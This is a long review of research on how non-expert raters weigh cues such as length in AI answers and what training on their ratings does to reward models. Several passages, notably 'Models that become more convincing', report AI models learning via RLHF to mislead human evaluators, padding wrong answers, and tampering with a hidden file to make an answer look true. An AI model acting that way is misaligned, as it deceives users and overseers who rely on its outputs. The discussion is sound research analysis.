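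Estimating each rater's weights from their judgments, instead of asking about them, takes more data than most raters provide. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people rewarded length. But participants had a median of six conversations, and when the researchers split each person's conversations in half, the weights from the two halves correlated at an average of only 0.02. The reasons people gave were much more repeatable, at 0.55 to 0.76, but they weren't necessarily accurate, since a person can give the same mistaken explanation every time.

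Information about individuals also did little to improve predictions of their choices. A model that used no personal information was right 65.8% of the time about which of two answers a participant would score higher. Adding participants' stated priorities did not detectably improve its accuracy, and adding their written requests improved it by 0.13 percentage points.

The participants rated models in late 2023 that are now long out of date and whose answers had a length limit. People who have since read thousands of AI answers may be more tired of long ones, or more used to them. Nobody independently checked whether the answers were correct, so the study has no criterion and can't show that participants gave length too much weight. The longer answers may have contained padding, or useful facts that the shorter ones left out.

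## When non-expert ratings give features of AI answers the wrong weight

Studies in which experts and non-experts judged the same AI outputs can help show whether non-experts give cues the wrong weight. The research on human experts suggests where the two groups are likely to differ.

### When misweighting does harm

Non-experts are most likely to misjudge an answer when they can't assess a valid cue, such as the dose in the drug case, but can easily see another cue that usually accompanies quality, such as length. People would have had little reason to start relying on length if it had never been related to quality.

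References are a similar case. A human author who cites twenty sources has usually done some reading, whereas a language model can produce twenty citations with very little computation. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that, across three rounds of evaluation, evaluators took an answer's density and its number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

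The mistake can persist if raters never learn how the advice turned out. Outcome feedback helped people little in the learning experiments, but without it, raters have no reason to suspect a problem.

Misweighting does little harm when the cues move together, as they did in the version of the drug example with correlated cues.

It also does little harm when the rater can check the answer directly. Someone who asks for a program that sorts their photos by date can run it and look at the photos, without understanding the code. But the check has to cover what matters. Running the program would not reveal whether it also leaves the photos open to anyone on the internet.

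### Experts and non-experts on the same answers

Few researchers have asked experts and non-experts the same questions about the same outputs. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) did so for emotional support. They collected Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

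Their main concern was *endorsement*, which means agreeing with the writer's account of what happened or who was to blame. "It makes sense that you're hurt" comforts the writer, while "your sister obviously did it on purpose" endorses their account. Both sound kind, but the second may reinforce an interpretation that is making the writer miserable.

Two expert annotators from a university counselling programme and 94 American adults used versions of the same checklist to look for endorsement, comforting and reframing (offering another way to see the situation). About three laypeople rated each answer, and the experts rated 60 of the same answers. In the first three rows of the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means roughly the agreement expected by chance.

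| | Comforting | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between individual laypeople | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between lay average and expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Reported by most laypeople when both experts saw it | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Reported by most laypeople when neither expert saw it | 41% | 20% | 14% |

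The last two rows suggest a milder problem than the blind spot for endorsement that Chi and colleagues attribute to lay evaluation. Laypeople missed more endorsement than comforting, but they raised far fewer false alarms about it. The gap between the two rows is almost the same for all three behaviours, at 45, 47 and 46 percentage points. So the laypeople distinguished endorsement from its absence about as well as they did comforting, but needed more convincing before they reported it. That should be easier to correct than an inability to detect it. The 60% figure is also rough, since it comes from 30 instances of endorsement.

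The experts were also an unreliable standard for endorsement, agreeing with each other at only 0.40. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Averages are more reliable than single ratings, so this doesn't show that one layperson is as good as one counsellor, but several laypeople together evidently picked up part of what the experts saw. Two language models using the checklist agreed more closely with the expert average, at 0.63 and 0.65.

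Laypeople also rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The friend's answers averaged 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78, well within the half-point margin that the researchers had set in advance for treating them as equal. This is only weak evidence that laypeople give endorsement no weight. Across the full set of answers, the friend agreed with the writer's account of events only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did, and with the writer's moral judgments only 7 points more often. Even if raters had taken off a full point for each kind of agreement, the friend's average would have fallen by only about 0.2 relative to the therapist's.

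Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement can be the right response to someone who really has been treated unfairly. They also did not measure how the answers affected anyone.

#### Medicine

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the same 90 answers that ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to patients' questions. The physicians clearly distinguished the models, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and conveying the right urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three models about equally well.

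But the two groups answered different questions. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and harm, while the laypeople rated how easy an answer was to understand and act on, and how much they trusted it. A layperson could find all three models easy to understand without being wrong. The physicians also reported invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings of any model, so the laypeople had few blatant errors to miss. The researchers had limited the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its completeness scores.

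Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025) that people trust AI medical advice too much even when its accuracy is low. This is dangerous for patients but, like the hail forecasters' overestimates, it matters less when people compare two answers. Comparisons mislead training only if people trust the wrong answer more than the right one.

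#### Summaries and legal advice

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that crowd workers and experts disagreed badly about the quality of written summaries. On a scale where 0 means chance, their agreement was 0.02 on coherence, 0.06 on relevance and −0.35 on consistency. Gemma 3, a language model, reached 0.65 agreement with the experts on consistency.

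The negative figure for consistency can be explained by a difference in strictness. The experts gave mostly high marks and the crowd spread its marks more evenly, and measures of this kind fall when raters differ in strictness as well as when they differ in ranking. The figure therefore doesn't establish that the crowd liked inconsistent summaries. The crowd also did not separate the four qualities it was rating, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to train on such ratings. The workers may have formed one general impression of each summary and reported it four times.

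In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), laypeople who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on lawyers' advice. The researchers let the advice vary in length and complexity, so either feature could explain the preference. The preference would be a mistake only if the model's advice was worse.

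A language model can also grade like a non-expert. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had GPT-4o, now an old model, grade AI-written answers to a Polish legal examination. Its marks for style and language were close to the examiners'. But even though it had been given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it rated the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument far higher than the examiners did, and it overlooked many weaknesses that they had pointed out.

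#### Code and science

Non-experts can check some things about code directly, such as whether it runs, and they seem to rely on those checks too much. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) reviews research in which developers often treated a program as validated once it ran, and users rated AI-written code as more secure than it was. A program can run perfectly and still be insecure. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), researchers asked AI tools for scripts as a non-expert might, and every script contained a security flaw. They argue that a non-expert reading the code would not see these flaws. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

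However, job experience doesn't guarantee the relevant knowledge. During coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a developer with about a year and a half of professional experience caught a critical flaw in access permissions that more senior developers had missed. One case is weak evidence, but the researchers concluded from their interviews and sessions that specific security knowledge and a habit of checking mattered more than seniority.

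In science, experts may not be a reliable standard. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts to choose the better of two AI-produced research reports, and two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If one report in each pair was better, one of the two experts was wrong in the 42% of cases where they disagreed, so the experts' average accuracy cannot have exceeded 79%. It was probably lower, since both experts can be wrong when they agree. Replacing lay raters with experts would not help much with judgments like these unless developers also combined several experts' opinions.

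#### Where non-experts did as well

Experts sometimes share the preferences that people worry about in laypeople. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) asked both therapists and members of the public to rate answers to mental health questions. Participants rated the language models' answers above those of licensed therapists on every quality. The therapists who gave ratings were still reluctant to recommend language models for anything beyond general information, so they may have had concerns that the ratings did not cover.

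Some non-experts also have relevant knowledge from experience. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examined LLM advice for people whose partners or others use phones, accounts or trackers to control them. Experts recorded 80 cases in which an answer should have warned that changing a password or removing spyware could provoke the abuser. Survivors of such abuse who read the advice raised the same fear, although they were laypeople in computer security.

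Experts and survivors objected to other advice for different reasons. The models sometimes recommended radio-frequency detectors to find hidden devices. The experts classed this advice as inaccurate because such detectors mostly don't work, while some survivors objected that they were expensive and complicated. Both groups would mark the advice down. But if the recommended detector were cheap and simple and still didn't work, only the experts would have a reason to object.

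### Training on the wrong weights

In the drug example, the true weights for dose, contraindication and length were 0.7, 0.5 and 0. The physician's weights were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the layperson's were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. A reward model that learns either set will score changes to an answer in proportion to those weights, so training on the layperson's could make answers much longer and only a little more accurate.

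We can compare the two reward models by moving the answers one unit in the direction each model favours. One unit means that the squares of the changes in the three cues, measured in standard deviations, add up to 1. The effect on true quality is the sum of each change multiplied by its cue's true weight.

| | Physician ratings | Lay ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Change in dose accuracy | +0.76 | +0.27 |
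| Change in naming the contraindication | +0.64 | +0.14 |
| Change in length | +0.13 | +0.95 |
| Change in true quality | +0.85 | +0.26 |
| Change in true quality if length counts −0.3 | +0.81 | −0.03 |

If length makes no difference to quality, training on lay ratings still improves the answers, but less than a third as much as training on physician ratings does. If length makes answers somewhat worse, perhaps because people stop reading before they reach the warning, training on lay ratings lowers quality slightly. In both cases, the new answers would score 0.73 higher than the old ones under the laypeople's own rule. A developer who tested the system on similar raters would therefore see a clear improvement even in the second case, where quality fell.

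The best possible unit of change would raise quality by 0.86 when length doesn't matter. Physician ratings therefore produce 99% of the possible gain and lay ratings 30%, the same figures as their matching. In this simple model, a developer can use a group's matching to predict how much of the possible gain its ratings will produce.

#### How training breaks the correlation

A cue that correlates with correctness helps lay raters only while the correlation lasts, and training can end it. Suppose an AI system writes 50 long answers and 50 short ones, and 40 of the long answers are correct but only 20 of the short ones. Lay raters who prefer long answers are then using a good cue. But training on their choices eventually makes every answer long, so length no longer helps them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

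The system could make every answer long in two ways. If it replaces its short answers with the kind of long answers it already writes, 80 in 100 will be correct, up from 60. If it pads the short answers without correcting them, still only 60 will be correct, but the wrong ones will look better. Either way, length will no longer help anyone tell good answers from bad, because every answer will be long.

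Length and accuracy went together because something else, such as careful writing, produced both. Training rewards length directly, and adding words is usually easier than getting more doses right. Consider the earlier version of the drug example, in which every pair of cues is correlated at 0.5. If training only makes some of the system's existing answers more common, and the cues follow bell curves, training on lay ratings achieves 76% of the possible gain. If training can change each feature separately, it achieves only 30%.

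The ideal formula for training describes the first kind of change, since it only reweights answers that the system could already write. But when the penalty for drifting is weak, training can shift most of the weight to answers that were once extremely rare. Long answers may have been accurate among the ordinary answers but not among these rare ones.

Sometimes the valid cue isn't in the answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives the example of a model that answers a question in a pleasing way, then alters a file the user can't see to make the answer appear true. If the user rewards the answer, training encourages the tampering too. A subject expert who saw only the answer would have the same problem as a layperson.

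Reward models can also choose the right answer for a poor reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reward models wrote a critique before choosing between answers. About 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even from leading models. In one case, the reward model rated two answers about the French Revolution as equally accurate and chose one for its structure. A human reviewer chose the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

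Training that rewards only the final choice rewards those two reasons equally. The 20–30% figure may be somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues judged critiques by how similar they were to a human reviewer's, and a critique can make a sound point that the reviewer left out.

### Models that become more convincing

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to write more or less assertively. Annotators were less likely to notice factual errors and inconsistencies in assertive answers, and they gave unassertive answers the lowest ratings. Those models are long obsolete, and the experiment tested how people rate answers, not how training on those ratings changes a model.

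Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) took that next step in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models on two tasks whose answers the researchers could check, then asked people whether the models' outputs were correct. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. People with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the programming task, students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests of their own.

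| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after the model was trained, but the outputs were hardly any more likely to be correct. People didn't put in less effort after the training. They spent the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the programs written by the trained model. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

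In the programming task, training undermined a useful cue, which was whether a program passed a few simple tests. In a pilot study, people had judged programs by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a person wrote. After training, some passed all three to five tests people tried. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, which made people depend on tests even more.

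None of these raters was a layperson in the sense of the drug case. They had relevant skills but little time, so they could miss a valid cue that they would have recognised given an hour. The results therefore don't show how much worse people without those skills would do, which Wen and colleagues list as a question for further work.

#### Later tests

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and came to doubt it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models for the reading task never saw the text the questions were about, so the models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The model in training usually couldn't check either, because the software cut the texts so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable.

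Chandna and colleagues repeated the version that used general chatbot preferences, but used a newer model that could reason before answering and gave both models the whole text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. When they kept the newer model but cut the texts short again, accuracy stayed close to 50%, though it did not fall as the reward increased.

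They tested only one of the three setups and had no human raters, so they haven't shown that people would find the corrected model less misleading. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming result. They still think training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the text from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long text either. That fairly describes many rating jobs, but the raters in their study did have the text, and the original paper presented the training as standard practice.

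The two experiments fit the conditions at the start of this discussion fairly well. When the reward model had no access to the evidence, training made arguments more convincing but not more accurate. When the evidence was available, training with a reward model built from the preferences of ordinary chatbot users improved accuracy by 23 percentage points. So non-expert preferences can be good enough to train on when the evidence is available. But this reward model was a language model that could process the whole text, and it may have detected errors that a hurried person would have missed. The same approach could fail if neither the raters nor the reward model could recognise the valid cue.

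### Preference and error

Laypeople may value things that experts overlook. An answer is of little use to someone who can't follow it, and physicians may be poor judges of what patients can follow. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete were the ones laypeople found harder to understand. Using a reward model trained only on the physicians' ratings could make answers even harder for laypeople to understand.

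The researchers who studied advice for abuse survivors held that experts cannot judge how easily a survivor could act on an answer, so they asked 114 survivors instead. The survivors did not rate the answers that experts considered perfect significantly higher than the others. There were only 22 perfect answers, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference. But there is also no reason to expect a close match, because accurate advice can still be impossible to follow for someone who shares a home and a phone plan with the abuser.

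We can separate a preference from an error by asking whether the rater would change their mind after learning the relevant fact. Suppose a layperson prefers a long answer to a short one, then learns that the long one recommends an overdose. If they switch, their first choice was an error by their own standards. If both answers give the right dose and they still choose the longer, friendlier one, that is a preference, and a physician has no special authority to overrule it.

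Legitimate preferences also make only a limited case for lay ratings. If people benefit from longer answers, length deserves a positive weight. In the drug example, with the other true weights unchanged, that weight would have to exceed about 0.72 for training on lay ratings to improve true quality more than training on physician ratings, which would mean that length mattered slightly more than getting the dose right. With a weight of 0.3, which is generous, one unit of training would raise true quality by 0.89 under physician ratings and by 0.54 under lay ratings.

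A rater's preference may also be legitimate for the rater but wrong for the people who will read the answers. The laypeople in the study by Chi and colleagues judged replies to someone else's distress. Professional raters may like headings and a thorough explanation, while someone awake with back pain wants to know what dose of painkiller to take.

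## Teaching non-experts which cues matter

If the layperson in the drug example adopted the true weights for dose, contraindication and length, their achievement would rise from 0.19 to 0.63. Developers could try to teach raters those weights by telling them which answer was better (outcome feedback), showing them their captured weights (cognitive feedback), or telling them how each cue relates to quality (task information).

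Outcome feedback leaves the rater to work out what was wrong with the worse answer. Cognitive feedback can reveal a habit the rater didn't know about, but gives them no reason to change it. A rater who thinks thorough answers are better may be pleased to learn that their ratings reward length. Task information gives the rater the correct weights, which may be why it worked best in the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed. But someone has to find those weights first, either by checking many answers or by trusting an expert. Researchers often show people their own weights and the correct ones together, and call that cognitive feedback too.

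### Why outcomes alone teach so little

Larrick and Feiler point out that outcomes are an accurate guide only when the task is predictable. In a noisy task, even a rater with perfect memory needs many outcomes. If a cue correlates with quality at 0.3, the rater needs about 43 answers to distinguish it from a useless cue at the usual 5% significance level, even with only one cue to consider.

With several cues, the rater must also decide which ones to credit for a good outcome. Mi and Summerfield (2026) studied this in *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task*, using a game in which people predicted sun or rain from geometric shapes. Each of the six shapes had a fixed weight. One group trained on single shapes and the other on three shapes at a time. Both groups then practised briefly with three shapes at a time and took a test in the same format, without feedback.

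The people who trained on single shapes did better on the test, although they had less practice with trials like those in it. The advantage held in two further experiments, one of which included combinations that neither group had seen in training. People who trained on three shapes at a time gave the shapes too little weight.

Mi and Summerfield explain this with a simple learning rule. After each outcome, a cue's weight changes by

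α × (outcome − predicted probability)

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α is the speed of learning. People can base the prediction on all the cues present or, with less effort, on each cue as if it were alone.

Suppose a rater gives a correct dose a weight of 2 and length a weight of 0, and turns the total into a probability with the same formula that reward models use. The rater sees a long answer with the correct dose, then learns that it was good. If the rater had used both cues to predict this, the predicted probability would have been 0.88, so the weight for length rises by only 0.12α, where α is the learning rate. If the rater had used length alone, the predicted probability would have been 0.5, so the weight rises by 0.5α, about four times as much. If 80 in 100 long answers are good, a rater who keeps learning from length alone will end up giving it a weight of about 1.4, even if the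 dose fully explains why long answers are more often good. A mixture of the two methods fitted Mi and Summerfield's data best, with people often falling back on the easier method of learning from each cue separately when several are present.

A developer could apply this by training raters on pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as a paragraph that gives a safe dose and a copy that gives a dangerous one. However, the cues in these experiments, such as a square, were easy for participants to recognise.

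### Lectures and practice

Knowing that a cue is irrelevant may not stop it from influencing someone. In *Reducing the influence of irrelevant information on experienced decision makers*, Gaeth and Shanteau (1984) tested 12 students who were experienced judges of soil and found that irrelevant information affected their judgments. A lecture much like an ordinary class barely reduced the effect. The interactive training that followed, in which the students practised making judgments, reduced it significantly and also made their judgments more accurate. When Gaeth and Shanteau retested five of the students more than a year later, the training still seemed to be helping.

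All 12 judges had the lecture before the practice, so the practice may have worked partly because the lecture had prepared them. The sample was also small, and the five judges who returned may not have been typical. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct raters with a page of written instructions, which is much more like the lecture than the practice. The lecture may have done so little partly because decision makers cannot "identify and separate the effect of irrelevant information", as *Cognitive feedback in environments characterized by irrelevant information* (1995) puts it. A rater told to ignore length can sincerely try to and still find the longer answer more convincing.

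The soil judges were already experienced, so their training mainly had to break a bad habit. Similar training might teach a layperson to stop favouring long answers, but the soil judges' results give much less reason to expect that a layperson could learn to recognise a wrong dose in a few sessions.

### Better estimates, same decisions

Physicians who see a patient with a sore throat have to judge whether the cause is streptococcus, a bacterium that antibiotics can treat, before a throat culture provides the answer. *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* (1990) describes a course for 11 experienced physicians at student health services, with a one-hour lecture, three computer sessions of cognitive feedback on cues, and monthly reports of the percentage of throat cultures that were positive. Afterwards, the physicians were better at predicting the culture results of simulated patients. The course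 combined three kinds of teaching, so the improvement can't be credited to the feedback on cues alone. Someone who has been overestimating the risk, for example, can improve a great deal just by learning how rare the infection is.

Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995), in *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, examined whether better estimates of disease probability change how physicians treat real patients. At a student health service in Pennsylvania, training greatly reduced physicians' overestimates of the chance of streptococcus, but they prescribed antibiotics to 40% of patients after the training, up from 34.5% before. If we treat the patients as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 14, so the training is unlikely to have reduced prescribing much. The relation between patients' symptoms and their treatment also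 stayed roughly the same. At a comparison site in Nebraska, where physicians heard a standard lecture, neither their estimates nor their prescriptions changed much.

The study reanalyzed data that the researchers had collected for another purpose, and it doesn't establish why prescribing didn't fall. Physicians may have prescribed for reasons other than the probability of infection, such as a patient's wishes or fear of missing a serious case. Raters could respond to training in the same way. After a course on drug safety, a layperson might correctly say that the long ibuprofen answer is probably unsafe, but still prefer it because it is kind and easy to follow. A developer who tests raters only on what they learned would miss this, so the test has to include the choices that will train the model.

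### Training people who rate AI

Developers have long tried to shape raters' judgments, though usually towards the developers' own. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI researchers gave raters instructions and about 100 example comparisons in a 2019 project. OpenAI later chose raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. Selecting for agreement produces raters who weigh cues as the researchers do, even where the researchers are mistaken.

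Intensive training can work. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports on a project that pays people to describe videos in detail. New annotators typically need one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on exams with unfamiliar material, and this training is the project's largest single cost. Annotators whose accuracy stays low may have to correct their own work or do extra onboarding tasks. But these annotators can see everything they need in the video, whereas a layperson checking a drug dose needs information that isn't in front of them.

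Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested in controlled experiments whether raters can learn to judge by a particular rule. Participants compared two short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught everyone these values, then trained some participants to judge a route by the points it had collected so far and others to judge it by *regret*, which is how far the route fell short of the best possible play. A third group received neither kind of training. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may do well when judged by points collected but badly when judged by regret.

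Both kinds of training brought people's choices closer to the intended rule. Displaying the relevant number next to each route also worked, even though nobody told participants to use it. Rewording the question had weaker effects that depended on the rule and the setting. These participants knew what every cue was worth from the start, but training still changed how they combined the cues.

The training transferred only partly to a new game with different values. People who had learned to count points kept doing so, but those who had learned the regret rule relied on regret no more than the untrained group did. They also reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect that learning a hard rule and then a new game had tired them out. Transfer matters a great deal in training AI raters, because a rater who has practised on answers about ibuprofen will soon have to judge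 one about tax.

Even successful training didn't always produce a better AI system. The researchers fitted reward models to the choices, then tested how well a vehicle trained on each model played. Choices from people trained on regret led to good play more often than choices from the untrained group. Choices from people trained to count points led to comparatively poor play, even though those people had followed their rule. With only ten participants in each group, these results need repeating, but they suggest that raters can faithfully apply a rule and still produce poor training data.

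### Help from an AI

A developer can give raters an assistant that points to the relevant features as they work, instead of training them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They asked crowd workers, not selected for fact-checking skill, whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Different groups of workers saw different parts of its output.

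The table shows workers' accuracy on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about. The AI's verdicts were right on only 60.5% of these.

| What the workers saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

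Only the version with search results and quotations significantly improved overall accuracy on these sentences. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. They left workers to draw their own conclusions. The verdict with its reasoning acted as an extra cue with modest validity, and workers gave it too much weight. An assistant meant to correct one kind of misweighting can therefore introduce another.

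In a later round, quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing workers the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone. These workers came from the same pool but had more experience, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Practice may have helped these workers more than the assistant did, though accuracy may also have risen because weaker workers dropped out between rounds.

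*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People mostly adopted good suggestions and did not get much better at catching bad ones.

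Xu and colleagues also had the model break each question into smaller ones and ask people for help with the parts it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but had no effect on the three tasks that involved spotting deception. They think the model asked about the subject of the conversation instead of whether one of the speakers was being deceptive. A helper that chooses the wrong cues can direct a rater's attention away from the right ones. These comparisons rest on few questions, since the whole set of hard questions had only 191.

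Showing people arguments on both sides may reduce their reliance on the AI helper, but the evidence conflicts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they followed a debate between two AI models. With a single AI adviser, the accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. Jain and colleagues also tested a short debate, in which the AI argued for both verdicts. It neither helped nor misled workers, and the researchers suggest that workers may have ignored it.

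Seeing an AI assistant make mistakes doesn't necessarily make people more careful either. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked tables of emissions data that an AI had already labelled. They handled the last seven tables almost the same way whether or not the AI had made errors in the first three. Participants with a less favourable attitude to AI corrected it more often. They sometimes changed correct labels, but they were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors.

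### Cues that a rater cannot see

Laypeople can often recognise bad medical advice without help. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 pieces of chatbot advice, five of which the researchers considered inaccurate, though no clinician had checked them. Between 62% and 87% of participants thought each accurate piece was accurate, while between 11% and 36% thought each inaccurate piece was. They were best at rejecting bad advice about heartburn and worst at rejecting bad advice about headaches that affect vision, which fewer people will have experienced. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. A general warning doesn't identify which sentence is wrong. The researchers did not vary the features of the advice independently, so the study can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer.

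Even people who know what to look for miss many errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked medical professionals, trainees and AI researchers to find factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. To encourage careful reading, they had the annotators judge each answer as a whole and then go through it section by section. GPT-5 looked for errors too. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections, mostly ones where the annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

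When the experts confirmed an error in a section, an average annotator had reported one there about 17% of the time, and GPT-5 about 75% of the time. These figures exaggerate the difference, since nearly half the sections were included only because GPT-5 had flagged them. The experts also read the annotators' and GPT-5's comments before finalising their judgments, which may have influenced them. When two experts reviewed the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time. Even so, the annotators evidently missed many errors, and GPT-5 missed some that the annotators had caught. The study had no group that judged only whole answers, so it can't show whether going section by section helped.

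Training can correct a rater's weights without improving their reading of the cues. In the drug example, the layperson's achievement with the true weights is 0.63 if they can tell whether the dose and the contraindication are right. Suppose their readings of both correlate with the truth at only 0.3, with errors unrelated to anything else. Their achievement is then 0.19, the same as before the training. If a dosing table lets them read the dose perfectly, their achievement rises to 0.48.

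A missing contraindication is harder to catch than a wrong dose, because the text contains no number to look up. A layperson who has been told that contraindications matter will find the warning about stomach ulcers and conclude that the answer has covered them. If the person asking also takes a blood thinner, the answer should warn that this makes ibuprofen more dangerous, but nothing on the page would lead the layperson to notice that the warning is missing. An assistant could point out the omission, but a layperson who can't judge whether the assistant is right can only trust it or ignore it.

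A physician could instead list the warnings that a good answer to this question must contain. The layperson, or a model applying the list as a rubric, would then only have to look for each one. This lets a non-expert notice omissions, but only those the physician anticipated, and a physician has to write a list for each kind of question.

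## Whether separate cue ratings beat an overall judgment

When a physician lists the warnings an answer must contain and a layperson checks for each one, nobody has to judge the answer as a whole. A developer could treat every cue this way. Experts would say which cues are relevant, someone would rate each answer on each cue, and a fixed formula would add up the ratings. Combining ratings with a formula instead of a person's judgment is called *mechanical combination*.

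Hospitals assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour. The person scoring the baby doesn't have to decide whether poor colour is worse than a weak reflex, because the formula gives the five signs equal weight.

Having people rate each cue separately and combining the ratings with a formula should work better than asking for an overall judgment if people lose a lot of information when they combine cues in their heads. It should work worse if their overall judgment draws on things the formula leaves out.

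### Biopsies and job applicants

The classic case for separate ratings is Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease. A regression on doctors' ratings of biopsy features predicted survival, but their overall ratings of severity did not. Dawes adds that some of the near-zero correlations for the overall ratings ran in the wrong direction, so that patients whose disease was rated more severe lived slightly longer.

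However, the comparison favoured the separate ratings, because the regression used the patients' actual survival times to set the weights, whereas the doctors had to rely on their own sense of what mattered. The doctors were also rating overall severity, which isn't quite the same as predicting survival. Dawes doesn't say how strongly the regression predicted survival, or whether adding up the feature ratings would have worked too. So it isn't clear that someone without survival data could have recovered the information that the overall ratings lost.

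The biopsies also left out important predictors of relapse. In *Hodgkins-Disease*, Colby, Hoppe and Warnke (1982) found that age, treatment and disease stage mattered more for relapse-free survival in 659 later patients than tissue features did. Some tissue features are also easier to read than others. For example, the nine pathologists in *Inter-observer variation in the histopathological reporting of Hodgkin's disease* (Holman, Matz and colleagues, 1983) found it comparatively easy to agree on whether nodules were present.

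Employers and universities have provided much more evidence, because they often have test scores and interview ratings for each applicant and later find out how the applicant did. The 2013 meta-analysis *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, collected 25 samples from 17 studies. Each study compared predictions of the same outcome made by a formula and by people such as counsellors or trained assessors. The people always had at least the information the formula used, and often had more. The table shows the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

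| What was predicted | Formula | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

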